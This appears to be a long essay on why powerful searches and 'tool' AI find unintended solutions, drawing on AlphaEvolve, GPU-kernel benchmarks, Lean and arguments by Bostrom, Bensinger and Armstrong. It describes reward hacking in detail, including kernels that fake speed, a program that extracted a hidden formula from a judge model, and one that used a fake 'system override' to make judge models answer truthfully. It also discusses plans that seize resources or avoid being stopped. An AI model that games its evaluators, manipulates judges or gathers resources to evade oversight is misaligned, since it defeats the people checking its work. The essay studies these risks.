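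This also partly supports the people in the reading group who recommended satisficing, economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting the first option that is good enough. Good-enough solutions are more common than perfect ones, so a search that stops at the first one tries fewer candidates and is less likely to encounter a flaw, though its answer is worse.

Real searches don't draw candidates at random. If a candidate that partly exploits a flaw scores slightly better than similar candidates, a search that improves its best candidates step by step will reach the full exploit much sooner than the formula suggests. But a search may also never propose the kind of candidate that exploits the flaw.

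The lesson does not hold if the verifier has no flaws, because p is then 0 however large the search is. It also does not hold if people find and repair flaws faster than the search grows. In the table, one good repair offsets a thousandfold increase in the number of candidates. But people can repair a flaw only after noticing it, and only if they can recover from the first failure. *Superintelligence 12* lists the lack of a second try among the features of the failures that worry Bostrom most.

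### Circuits that worked only where they evolved

The classic cases come from electronics. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. He used a chip whose connections a computer can rewire. The search could use 100 of the chip's cells but no clock, the component engineers would normally use to measure time. It ran 50 circuits per generation for about 5,000 generations. The computer set up each circuit on the physical chip and scored it by how well its output separated the tones.

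The final circuit worked almost perfectly, although nobody could fully explain how. A few of its cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit did worse without them. It also performed worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the chip, so it apparently relied on physical peculiarities of the silicon in its original location.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, reported a stranger case in 2002. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, but their search could use only transistors and not capacitors, which oscillators normally need. Some of the winning circuits were radio receivers that generated no signal of their own. They used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified signals from computers in the laboratory.

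Bostrom uses both experiments to show that a search can find solutions that human engineers would never consider. This can be an advantage, since Thompson's circuit did what he had asked with remarkably few parts. But both experiments tested the output in only one place. A radio receiver can pass for an oscillator in a room full of computers, but it is useless as one anywhere else. Neither search was powerful by today's standards, and Thompson's tried only about 250,000 circuits in all.

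### AlphaEvolve and its scoring code

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, does much the same with computer programs, and a language model proposes the changes. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It works in a loop:

1. A user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and gives the result a score.
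2. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes changed versions of them.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the new versions.
4. The better ones go back to the language model for the next round.

In one of their examples, the task is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating any triangles or four-sided loops. The score is the number of lines, minus a penalty for each forbidden shape. The language model usually writes a small search program instead of a drawing, and the program gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to find the best drawing it can. A run may need thousands of these programs, and each can try millions of drawings. If a thousand programs try a million drawings each, they test a billion candidates, so a flaw that only one candidate in 100 million can exploit is almost certain to turn up.

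According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have reached any one of these results in a few months, but his team needed only a day or two for each, often in fields they did not know well.

AlphaEvolve also found flaws in the scoring code. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon", and Terence Tao, one of the four authors, describes an example in the blog post *math discovery at scale* (Tao, 2025). They wanted a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Because computers round decimals, the verifier accepted distances that were equal to a high precision. AlphaEvolve soon returned polygons with many corners in almost the same place.

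Suppose, for illustration, that the verifier treats two distances as equal if they differ by less than a billionth. If four corners lie within a ten-billionth of each other, their distances from any fifth corner differ by at most a ten-billionth. The verifier therefore counts those distances as equal and the polygon passes, although it has none of the structure the mathematicians were looking for.

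The moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor, had a similar weakness. A verifier that checks the sofa only at certain moments will pass one that cuts through the wall between those moments. The team therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor the whole time. AlphaEvolve then came within 0.02 per cent of the best known sofa, and for a three-dimensional version it found one that the authors believe is larger than the two earlier candidates. For other problems, the team replaced rounded decimals with exact arithmetic, or had the evaluator use the worst-case value wherever it could not measure precisely.

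Sometimes the evaluator tested only part of what the prompt specified. In a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the task is to cover an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible while leaving exactly one square free in every row and column. An easy method takes 2n − 2 tiles, or 4,048 for n = 2025, while the minimum is 2,112. The team clearly instructed AlphaEvolve to find a method that works for every n, but scored it only on perfect squares such as 2025. AlphaEvolve found the best arrangement for all perfect squares, but its programs performed unevenly on other values of n.

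The most interesting cases are two experiments in which cheap language models were part of the evaluator. In the first, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. They earned 1,000 points for each correct answer. They lost 1 point each time they looked up the function's value at some number, and 10 points each time they questioned a language model that had been given the function. This model was instructed to answer simple questions without giving the function away. After a while, the programs began asking whether the function was periodic, using a wording that sometimes made the model repeat the whole formula. The highest-scoring programs were then those that extracted the formula fastest. The team limited the model to "yes" and "no", which stopped the leak, but its answers were often wrong.

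The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only about one door. The doors hide $0, $100 and $110, and the player may ask two yes-or-no questions. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should win $110 every time. The strategy averaged only $83, because the models playing the guards made mistakes on questions of the form "If I were to ask you whether...".

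Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The language model that wrote the programs then proposed in its notes attacking the simulation instead of solving the puzzle. Its final program won $110 every time. The program told the guards that a system override had suspended their personalities and that they must answer truthfully.

Although the puzzle had nothing to do with manipulation, part of the evaluator could be manipulated, and manipulative wording scored better. This makes Grace's distinction between scoring plans and scoring messages less reassuring. If a person or a language model scores the plans, whatever impresses that judge raises the score, and much of what people want from AI can only be checked by such a judge.

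In all these cases the mathematicians recognised the unintended solutions, often because they were absurd, and improved the evaluator. The only harm was some lost time, which supports the view that people can repair flaws as they appear. Still, Tao says designing an evaluator without exploitable flaws takes a good deal of human effort, and leading experts built these evaluators for problems they understood unusually well.

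### Shortcuts in AI-written GPU code

Unintended solutions are harder to spot in software, where a wrong program can look much like a right one. Several groups have measured this on GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations on graphics chips. The obvious criterion for a kernel is that it gives the same results as a reference program in less time.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading language models on 250 such problems. One was ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. The test data were random numbers between 0 and 1, so none were negative. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether its input had the same dimensions as the test data and, if so, returned the input unchanged. The kernel passed and appeared to run 374 times as fast as the reference.

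Each model had five attempts at each problem, and the benchmark reported the fastest kernel that passed. Even this very small search favours shortcuts, because a kernel that computes ReLU is slower than one that does no work.

Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiplied the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. Multiplying by −1 caught most of the failures. Earlier researchers had varied the dimensions of the data instead, which would have missed the ReLU kernel because it contains a correct program for any other dimensions. The hidden tests alone changed the results on 11.6 per cent of the problems. Some of these failures may have been ordinary bugs rather than shortcuts.

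The reference program had been running with a standard fast mode of the chip switched off, which made the models look better than they were. With that corrected and the hidden tests added, GPT-5.5's kernels fell from an average of 1.43 times the reference's speed to 0.88 times. On most problems, the slow reference accounted for more of the drop than the shortcuts did. A criterion can mislead even when no model exploits it, if the people who set it up choose the wrong baseline.

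After the repairs, Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the 453 kernels that still passed and still beat the reference. Both models flagged six of them, and the team judged four to be hacks. One was supposed to multiply each of about a billion numbers by the label of its column and average the results, but it used the row labels instead. Because the numbers and labels were random, the average came out almost the same. The hidden tests missed this because they changed the size and sign of the numbers but left them random.

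The count of four could be too low or too high. Eight kernels that only one of the judges flagged contained wrong algebra that happened to give results within the permitted error. One of the four, a kernel for running products, stopped multiplying once the product reached exactly zero. Every later product is also zero unless a later input is infinite or undefined, so it is a matter of opinion whether this kernel cheated or was just efficient.

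The team got rid of all four by asking for new kernels without showing the model the test data. They warn that a model allowed to revise its kernel after feedback from hidden tests might fit the kernel to those tests without fixing the underlying bug.

Other benchmarks have more varied flaws. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes six kinds of hack that appeared during reinforcement learning. In one, the new program calls the reference program it is meant to replace. In another, it does the same and then passes the result through a custom kernel that only copies it. The paper recommends checking automatically which parts of the code can run and having a language model review the rest. Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to seek high scores for their own sake, but a plain search for the fastest kernel would find the same shortcuts.

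In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker NVIDIA ran an AI agent that repeatedly tested and improved its kernels on 235 problems. They flagged 14.5 per cent of its submissions as attempts to game the evaluator, even though they had already removed problems whose descriptions left room for this. They also score kernels against a physical limit, the shortest time in which the chip could do the calculation. If a kernel seems to beat this limit, either the measurement has been gamed or the limit is wrong.

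Another approach is to test the kernel where people will use it. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) describes kernels that move their work to a separate queue on the chip, so that the timer stops before the work is done. The results may be ready in time for a later check. In a complete AI system, which needs each result for the next step, the delay either lengthens the response time or leads to wrong output. The benchmark therefore puts the kernels into such a system and runs the timer in a separate process that they can't access. Similarly, a test in a different room would have exposed Bird and Layzell's radio.

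### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics is the best case for a tool because its verifiers can be nearly flawless. AlphaEvolve's evaluators were mostly ordinary programs with the usual weaknesses, whereas Lean checks each step of a proof with a small core program called the kernel. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how many attempts failed before it, or whether its author was trying to deceive. Unless the kernel has a bug, a search can try a billion false proofs without getting one accepted.

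The guarantee only covers the statement as written in Lean. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction stops there, so 2 − 3 is 0. If someone forgets this convention and asks for two different natural numbers a and b with a − b = 0, which don't exist in ordinary arithmetic, a search will immediately return a = 2 and b = 3 with a valid proof. Contradictory assumptions in a theorem are even worse, because any conclusion follows from them.

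The guarantee also depends on the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, a talk on the classification of finite simple groups, van Doorn (2019) showed how to state this very long theorem in a few lines of Lean. He was interested only in the statement, so he added an axiom that every proposition is true, which lets the user skip any proof. This is a sensible shortcut for writing down statements, but it would also let Lean accept a proof that 1 = 2. Anyone who receives a proof from an AI should therefore have Lean list the axioms the proof uses, which takes one command.

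Wrong statements are common even in material that experts have used for years. In 2025 Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh reviewed miniF2F, a standard collection of 488 competition problems, each written in both ordinary and formal language. The two versions did not fully match for more than half of the problems. Some mismatches were outright errors, and others only made the problem easier.

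They also tested AI systems on the whole task, from reading a problem in English to proving it in Lean, and only counted a proof if it proved the original problem. The best result was 36 per cent. Researchers had reported 97 per cent for translating problems into Lean and 69 per cent for proving them, which together would suggest about 67 per cent. After the team corrected the collection, the best result rose to 70 per cent. Much of the gap therefore came from statements that didn't mean what people thought they meant. These are school competition problems, and the rate may be quite different for research mathematics, where the definitions are harder but more people check important statements.

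The classification shows how well the method can work. A group is a collection of transformations that people can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations of a cube that leave it looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them all: 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which translated the whole proof into Lean in 24 days. The Lean version is 43.1 million lines long.

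Reading all that would be hopeless, but nobody has to. A reader who trusts Lean only needs to check the axioms, the few lines that state the theorem, and the definitions it relies on. These definitions take some work, since they include all 26 sporadic groups, and a mistake in one of them would change the theorem. But mathematicians have known the list for decades, so they know exactly what the definitions should be.

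The checker was also stricter than human reviewers had been. Axiom found many small errors in the published articles and 34 places where the Lean proof needed a noteworthy departure from them. The most serious involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that a published argument for the theorem was flawed and that they proved it another way. With an ordinary verifier, the agents might have got past such a gap with an argument that only looked convincing, but Lean accepts only valid arguments.

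Lean can't rule out wrong statements, but mathematicians can make them less likely. A Chinese team working on part of the same theorem treats faithfulness to the original articles as a separate problem. Han (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the team's system has the translations reviewed independently, and stops to ask a person when something is doubtful. The system also resolved a conflict between the definitions in two classic works. In November 2026 Axiom translated a 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry. Axiom explains in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* that every formal statement has a tag that links to the original text, so readers can compare the two.

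This is easiest when there is an original to compare with. An AI system that develops a new theory may write the definitions as well as the proofs, so people will have to work out what its theorems mean before they can decide whether those are the theorems they wanted.

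## When the answer is right and acting on it is dangerous

A true answer, or a plan that works exactly as promised, can still do great harm once somebody acts on it. Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the later name of the Singularity Institute), thinks this holds for almost every plan with a sufficiently ambitious aim. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he argues that the danger of advanced AI lies in plans, meaning sequences of actions that push the world into a state that is very hard to reach. He rejects the common idea that it comes from something murky about agents. If he is right, a tool that only displays its plan stops being safe when someone carries the plan out.

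### A plan drawn at random

Bensinger's example is whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Suppose someone took every plan anyone could write for inventing fast whole-brain emulation and threw out the ones that wouldn't work. They then drew one of the rest at random, with shorter plans more likely to come up, and pressed a button that carried it out. Bensinger thinks this would very probably kill everyone, even though nothing in the example has a goal.

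He gives three reasons. The task is so hard that a successful plan will usually involve gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it involves gathering as many resources as possible and removing anything that might get in the way. And people compete for those resources, because they need food, water, air and sunlight, and might interfere, for example by building a rival AI that carries out a different plan. He accepts that some successful plans would be harmless but thinks the vast majority would not.

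The random draw shows where the argument could fail. The usual way to favour short plans is to halve a plan's weight for every extra bit of length, where a letter of ordinary text takes about eight bits. If a deadly plan is L bits long and a harmless one is k bits longer, their weights are

2^(−L) and 2^(−(L + k)),

so the deadly plan is 2^k times as likely to come up. For k = 20, which is less than three letters, that is about a million to one. Deadly plans therefore dominate the draw if it takes even a few extra words to tell a plan to leave people alone. But if the extra words are the ones about seizing resources, harmless plans dominate by just as much.

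One reader asked Bensinger why most plans would be deadly if all we know about them is that they succeed. The reader guessed that a plan that takes control of everything is more likely to succeed, so more of its minor variations are also among the successful plans. This is plausible, but nobody knows how large the effect is.

It also matters that the plan has to work from a single press of the button. Nobody can know in advance how every experiment on the brain will turn out, so the plan must be able to deal with surprises. The shortest such plan may be one that builds a system that thinks for itself. Many plans in the draw would then contain an agent, even if no agent had written them. People who work in stages can look at the results of each stage and ask for a new plan, so no single plan needs to be that powerful.

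*A critique of MIRI's The Problem* questions why a superintelligence would want people's atoms, when taking them means destroying rare and complex things to get common elements that it could find anywhere in the universe. That is a fair question about atoms, but it is a weaker objection to Bensinger, whose list of resources includes air and sunlight. A plan that covered most of the Earth's farmland with solar panels would starve people without taking their atoms. The danger depends a lot on how much a plan can gain by using more resources, since one that needed only a single laboratory and a fixed budget would not starve people this way.

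Another reader compared Bensinger to a hunter-gatherer who hears about airlines and microchips and assumes that nobody could organise them without enslaving much of the world. The reply in the same discussion was that people built the airlines, and people have human values. On that view, we can learn little from the human record about plans that don't come from people.

### Why real planners differ from a random draw

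Nobody draws plans at random. Critics of a similar argument about AI systems with randomly chosen goals pointed out that almost all random strings of letters are gibberish, yet books are readable. Similarly, almost all random computer programs crash, but we can infer little from this about the programs people use, because programmers chose every line.

One defender replied that most programs do crash at first. Programmers run them and fix what fails, so other people see only the version that works. The comparison is therefore less comforting for a plan that could kill everyone, because nobody can run it to see what goes wrong. Its users could test some parts on a small scale, but they would have to find the other mistakes by reading the plan.

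Bensinger admits that random plans are not a very good model of what machine learning produces. He claims only that current methods are heading towards something more like random plans than like the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses. He argues that most plans seem safe to us because they are weak or come from human brains, which have a lot in common.

An AI researcher objected that Bensinger was wrong about how training works. The researcher said that training doesn't choose at random among all the models that would do well on the data, and that data produced by people teaches a model at least some human ways of thinking. The researcher also disputed the idea that search tends to produce random-looking plans, since human brains came out of a long process of search and human plans don't look random.

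Bensinger had already argued that a system trained on human data may work very differently from a person, even if it imitates people well enough to invent whole-brain emulation. A meteorologist, similarly, can model clouds without being a cloud. One reader suggested asking such a system only how a human would do the job, and then following that plan. This would rule out many strange plans, but if the job is beyond human ability, an accurate answer would describe a failed attempt.

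A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model trained on human text proposes a strange plan once in a million times and a human-like plan otherwise, and that strange plans succeed one time in ten. If the job is easy, human-like plans may also succeed one time in ten, so only about one in a million of the successful plans is strange. If the job is so hard that human-like plans succeed once in a billion times, the ratio of strange successes to human-like ones is

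(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ (1/1,000,000,000) = 100.

About 99 per cent of the successful plans are now strange, even though the model is the same. Strange plans aren't necessarily deadly, and on a very hard job they might fail as often as the others. But the example shows that training on human text protects us less when someone generates many plans and keeps only those that would work.

One of the speakers in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* also thinks the problem is in "the actual raw difficulty of the search", although people look for it in the AI that makes the decisions. An oracle that only outputs plans would therefore have the same problem.

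### Proofs, plans and broken ciphers

Difficulty alone does not make an answer dangerous. The Riemann hypothesis was an open problem for 167 years, but anyone could pick a valid proof of it at random without coming to harm. A proof's validity depends only on its text and the axioms, so more land, money or computers can help someone find a proof but can't make it more valid. But a plan works only if materials, machines and people behave as expected, so including steps to take control of them can make the plan more reliable.

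A commenter on *Tools versus agents* (2012), an essay by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used this difference to propose a "Math Oracle". The system would receive some axioms and a statement, prove or disprove the statement as fast as possible, and then return to its initial state. The commenter thought it would be safe because it could never work out what the outside world was like.

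Another commenter replied that such a system could only do abstract mathematics. If it also knew some physics, it would be very useful to engineers, but with enough knowledge of the Earth and its people it could become dangerous. In 2026 the AI systems that prove theorems are often language models such as Claude, which have learned a lot about people, so they lack the protection of knowing only mathematics.

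Even pure mathematics can do harm when practical systems depend on it. Much of the cryptography that keeps messages and payments private relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Anyone who finds a quick way to solve one of these problems can break the encryption that relies on it.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about such a discovery. While testing unreleased models over the previous few months, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in part of the cryptography that secures the internet. According to Anthropic (2026), the flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there all along. The companies added that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

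The companies did not name the vulnerable methods. They are also withholding how and exactly when they found the weaknesses, and they have restricted access to the findings. They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. In its own copy of the statement, OpenAI joins Anthropic in supporting the government's call for everyone to adopt the new standards faster. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

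Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other works against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use at the time.

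*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), from a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack was extremely easy to check. The researchers could share the code, and anyone could run it for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme to see whether it could recover secret keys and sign messages. The AES result was a subtler speed-up and harder to check, even with Lean.

Checking that an attack like the one on HAWK is correct also shows that it is dangerous. A thief could use a reliable verifier, so useful in mathematics, to confirm that the attack works. The danger doesn't depend on the AI having a goal or deceiving anyone. A tool in Karnofsky's sense could find the attack, describe it honestly and leave its use to people, some of whom might be criminals. The precautions announced in December all came after the discovery and depended on the finders choosing to keep the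 details to themselves.

### Whether people can catch the danger by reading

Any cryptographer can see that a working attack on a cipher is dangerous, but the danger of many other answers is much harder to see. Yudkowsky's chess engine could justify a pawn move only with billions of lines of play. In his higher-stakes example, a program recommends a DNA sequence and reports that it will produce a protein that cures cancer. People who ask why can't even check for themselves that the protein will fold into the shape the program predicts.

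Part of this problem is now smaller than in 2012. Programs such as AlphaFold predict the shapes of proteins with high accuracy, so researchers can check one program's answer against another's. They can also make the protein in a laboratory and examine it. But doctors cannot learn from the shape everything the protein will do in a patient over 20 years, so they would still need trials, as with any other drug.

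One remedy is to require an explanation that people can understand, but the program then needs a criterion for judging explanations, and nobody has found a simple one that works. The first three examples in the table, including the reader's example of the cheapest cure for a disease, come from Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky. The last two come from *Tools versus agents*.

| What the explanation should achieve | What could score well |
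|---|---|
| The user's beliefs become accurate | An accurate prediction of certain death, which leads the patient to suicide |
| The user's choice leads to a good result | A false statement that gets the user to do the right thing |
| The user is happy | Advice that persuades the user to take drugs |
| People later agree that the explanation was good | A plan that alters people's minds so that they agree |
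| The explanation covers a fixed list of facts | A plan that destroys something missing from the list, such as people's freedom to make their own decisions |

Armstrong thinks summarising plans well is nearly the whole problem. Suppose a user asks a tool how to prevent human suffering, and it offers two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. The user picks the cure. In practice, the list might start with countless ways to kill everyone, continue with countless ways to lobotomise everyone, and never reach the good plans. Armstrong thinks even this list would be useful, because the user would see that the criterion was wrong and could improve it.

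The steps of an efficient plan for killing everyone would be things like running a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, so the user would depend on the program's summary to learn what the plan would do. People couldn't compare examples to choose a good way of summarising, because they wouldn't know what the plans in the examples really do. They could practise on simple problems and check a few summaries in detail, but Armstrong considers that weak protection when the plan affects the whole future of humanity.

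People could still stop a plan halfway, but being able to stop could make things worse. If a plan starts with killing Abdul and then Beatrice, people will become suspicious and stop before it achieves its aim, so a program that takes this into account will rank it low. It will rank plans higher if nobody wants to stop them, or if nobody wants to until it is too late. Plans that use the program itself will also rank high, because it is one of the most powerful resources available. The program may therefore recommend that people keep coming back for advice or remove its restrictions, even though it wants neither.

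Some of Armstrong's readers thought he had made his argument too easy by imagining a program whose reasoning nobody could follow, when Karnofsky had pictured one that people could inspect. One reader suggested using simpler AI systems to monitor more complex ones, with people monitoring the simplest. Another replied that, apart from a few basic methods, most machine learning was already hard to interpret. Language models have strengthened that reply, but they have also made it much easier to have one AI system criticise another's plans.

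### Worlds chosen for how they look

*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (Armstrong, 2014) describes an AI that shows people an entire future world and a way to bring it about. They can examine the world for as long as they like, which gives them much better information than any summary could. The AI is evil, but its makers have forced it to be honest about everything it displays, so it can do harm only through its choice of world. It will choose what Armstrong calls a siren world, which seems irresistible but hides terrible suffering where the world is too complicated for people to find it.

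Armstrong then drops the AI from the scenario. If an AI could design a siren world, that world is one of the possible worlds, so a search through all of them will find it too. The search will also find "marketing worlds", which contain no deliberately hidden evil but are as impressive as possible to the people inspecting them.

A truly good world would probably score lower than a marketing world, because only the marketing world is designed to look good. Armstrong compares a group of independent, happy people with a group of puppets whose master can make them do anything and appear to feel anything. If an observer rates both groups on a scale that everyone knows, the puppets will score higher, because the happy people have other things to do besides proving they are happy.

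More checks don't solve this by themselves. If people filter the worlds with a summary, then automated tests, then a brief look, the search will return a world that passes all three. A programmer who finds a flaw in a verifier can fix it, but flaws in people's judgement are much harder to fix, and an inspector fooled by a siren world doesn't know that anything is wrong.

One reader objected that nobody can search through possible universes, so it was hard to see how anyone could be fooled by one. Armstrong replied that a smaller version of the problem is quite realistic. People might ask an AI to simulate the consequences of a choice, glance at the result and approve it. They would then be judging a future by its appearance, even without a huge search.

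Armstrong's remedy is to search less hard. Suppose that one world in a million looks acceptable, that nearly all of those are as good as they look, and that one world in a trillion is a siren world. Someone who takes the first world that looks acceptable has about a one in a million chance of getting a siren. Someone who rates 10 trillion worlds and takes the best will almost certainly get one, because there are about ten sirens among them and they have the highest ratings. But a search can also be too small. A random sample of 1,000 worlds would almost never contain a siren, but it would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a world that looks acceptable.

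He also suggests searching only among realistic choices. With 25 yes-or-no decisions about the future, there are 2^25 = 33,554,432 possible outcomes. That is too few outcomes for a siren or marketing world to be likely, but the decisions matter enough that some outcomes should be good. This protection fails if one of the decisions is to switch on an AI that tries to impress the inspectors.

Both remedies give up some of the best answers, and both rely on most worlds that look acceptable being good. That assumption seems reasonable for futures fairly similar to the present, but people have less reason to trust their judgement about strange ones.

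### Advice that gains nothing by persuading people

Siren worlds win because the inspectors' approval is part of the score, so it seems sensible to remove it. This is the point of Grace's distinction between searching for a plan the user could follow and searching for words that will sway the user. One of her readers described how this might work: the user asks what certain people could do to achieve some aim, and the program makes a plan as if it controlled their minds, then writes it out according to fixed rules. The reader warned that the people in the question should never include a tool AI.

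Users may still miss a harmful side effect. A program that assumes people will follow its plan can also recommend one that is dangerous if left unfinished. Suppose a city asks how to improve its hospitals, and the best plan closes the old ones before opening the new ones. This works if the city completes the plan but is a disaster if the money runs out halfway. To avoid such plans, the program has to predict what people will really do. But then plans score better if they keep people enthusiastic or hide bad news until it is too late to stop.

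A plan can also involve persuasion. If a new hospital needs voters' approval, a good plan will include a way to win them over. The program may recommend misleading other people, even though it has no reason to mislead its user.

Drexler made a similar suggestion in his 2019 report. Let p be the probability that a client accepts some advice, and V the average value of the results if the client accepts it. If refusing the advice has a value of 0, a program that aims for the best results overall ranks advice by p × V. It can raise this score by making the advice more persuasive, for example by playing down the risks. Drexler would have the program rank advice by V alone, so that being more persuasive doesn't raise the score.

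He would also have the program offer several options instead of one. For example, it might consider three proposals for protecting a town from floods. A wall costs $10 million and protects 90 homes, a wetland costs $6 million and protects 80, and a canal costs $12 million and protects 85. The program can drop the canal, which costs more than the wall and protects fewer homes. It doesn't need to decide how many dollars a home is worth, because the town can choose between the wall and the wetland.

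But V may still depend on how the program words its advice. If a doctor's program exaggerates how well a drug works, the patients who accept the drug may take it more regularly and recover more often. The exaggeration then raises V as well as p. The program can also get V wrong if it learns it from past cases. If only the fittest patients agreed to an operation, the operation will look better than it is for everyone else. Fixed rules for presenting advice would help with the first problem and careful statistics with the second, but the formula provides neither.

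Drexler acknowledges that his method doesn't prevent harmful options. Avoiding them depends on how good the options are and how well the program assesses them. A common thought experiment in AI safety shows how hard this can be. Someone asks a program for a design for a cheap fusion power generator and gets one that works. The program hasn't hidden anything, but the person never asks how easily people could turn the generator into a bomb. Drexler hopes that AI systems with good models of what people care about will raise such questions themselves, which would help if they recognise the danger.

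He was more worried about the market. If developers compete and customers choose the advice they like best, the most popular systems may be the most seductive ones, much as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. Later training already rewards language models for replies that people like, so companies would have to change it to follow his suggestion. Even then, ranking advice by V removes a reason to manipulate the client only if the trained system uses that ranking rather than pursuing some other goal it learned in training.

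## How goal pursuit can arise inside a search

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a powerful search might start to make its own plans, even if nobody had given it a goal. A program working on a hard problem can't try every solution, so it has to choose which ones to spend time on. He expects that a sufficiently sophisticated program will plan how it searches, and that the best plan may involve things outside the problem.

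### A search that manages itself

Many programs already manage their own searches. A chess engine decides which moves to examine deeply and how much time to use on each turn. Programmers can write the rules for such decisions by hand, but a program can also search for better rules. AlphaEvolve did this when its language model wrote small search programs and its evaluator kept the ones that found the best drawings.

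To compare ways of searching, a program has to score them, and the obvious score is the chance of finding a solution before time runs out. For example, a program might have 100 hours on one computer and a standard method with a 1 per cent chance of success each hour. Its chance of success within n hours is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Plan | Chance of a solution within 100 hours |
|---|---|
| Use the standard method throughout | 63% |
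| Spend 10 hours comparing methods, then use one that is twice as likely to succeed each hour | 84% |
| Spend 10 hours getting control of ten more computers, then use the standard method on all eleven | over 99.99% |

The plan with eleven computers wins easily, although the program doesn't value computers for their own sake. Computing power is an instrumental goal because it helps with almost any hard problem. In Bostrom's example, the plan also gets rid of anything that might interrupt the search, including people.

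The search can select such a plan only if the program considers it. To do that, the program has to represent the computer it runs on, the computers around it, and ways to get access to them. It also has to predict that using them would speed up the search. A program that represents only graphs can't do this, but a language model might, because its training data includes a great deal of text about computers.

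Karnofsky's separation of calculating from executing gives less protection here, because a program that manages its own search has to act on its decisions about the search, such as starting another process, before the calculation is finished. A user who sees only the final answer can't veto these steps, but the programmer can limit them by fixing the amount of computing power in advance and cutting the program off from other machines.

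### Gaining resources by trial and error

A search can also come to gain resources without any model of the machine it runs on. In the example from the online debate, a self-taught chess engine searches widely early on, which makes the operating system shut down other programs and frees memory. In an engine like AlphaZero, this behavior would form in the neural network that guides which moves the search explores, because the network learns from the results of games.

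The participant who described this adapted it from a real case in which programs evolving to play tic-tac-toe won by making the board so large that their opponents crashed. Neither story requires a program to know that other programs exist, but both depend on three conditions.

| Condition | In the chess example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Options that reach outside the problem | A wide search takes memory that other programs need | A hard limit on the engine's memory |
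| A way to discover their effect | The engine judges later positions better | So much variation between games that the benefit is lost in the noise |
| Selection on the result | Training strengthens whatever came before a win | Rules that stay the same from game to game |

An engine with fixed rules would therefore never develop the habit, however long it ran. The participant also conceded that AlphaZero's network might be unable to distinguish the benefit from random variation, but he thought a network with more direct control over the search should be able to learn from it.

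Another participant replied that the story depends entirely on how the computer manages its memory, and that a programmer who thinks about those details can prevent the problem by capping the memory, without any theory of goals. He suggested that safety researchers write a checklist of such failures for whoever builds the first general AI. The cap would certainly work for the chess engine. But this approach only helps if somebody has foreseen the failure, and a checklist for a general-purpose program would have to cover far more than memory.

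Bostrom's self-managing program meets the second condition by predicting the effect of getting more computers, so unlike the chess engine, it doesn't need thousands of games to find out that they help. This makes broad knowledge important, because a program that understands operating systems could work out in one step what the chess engine would have to discover by chance.

### Why a trained network is harder to inspect than a solver

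One member of Grace's reading group thought that an agent couldn't emerge unnoticed in a tool such as a constraint solver. A constraint solver finds values that satisfy a list of conditions, for example a school timetable in which no teacher is in two rooms at once. He pointed out that he could pause the program halfway, look at its state and predict exactly what it would do next, even though he could hardly predict the final timetable.

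This is a good answer for the solver. Its state consists of things like "maths, room 4, Monday at nine", and a programmer wrote every rule that changes them. The solver could start looking for more memory only if one of those rules made it do so.

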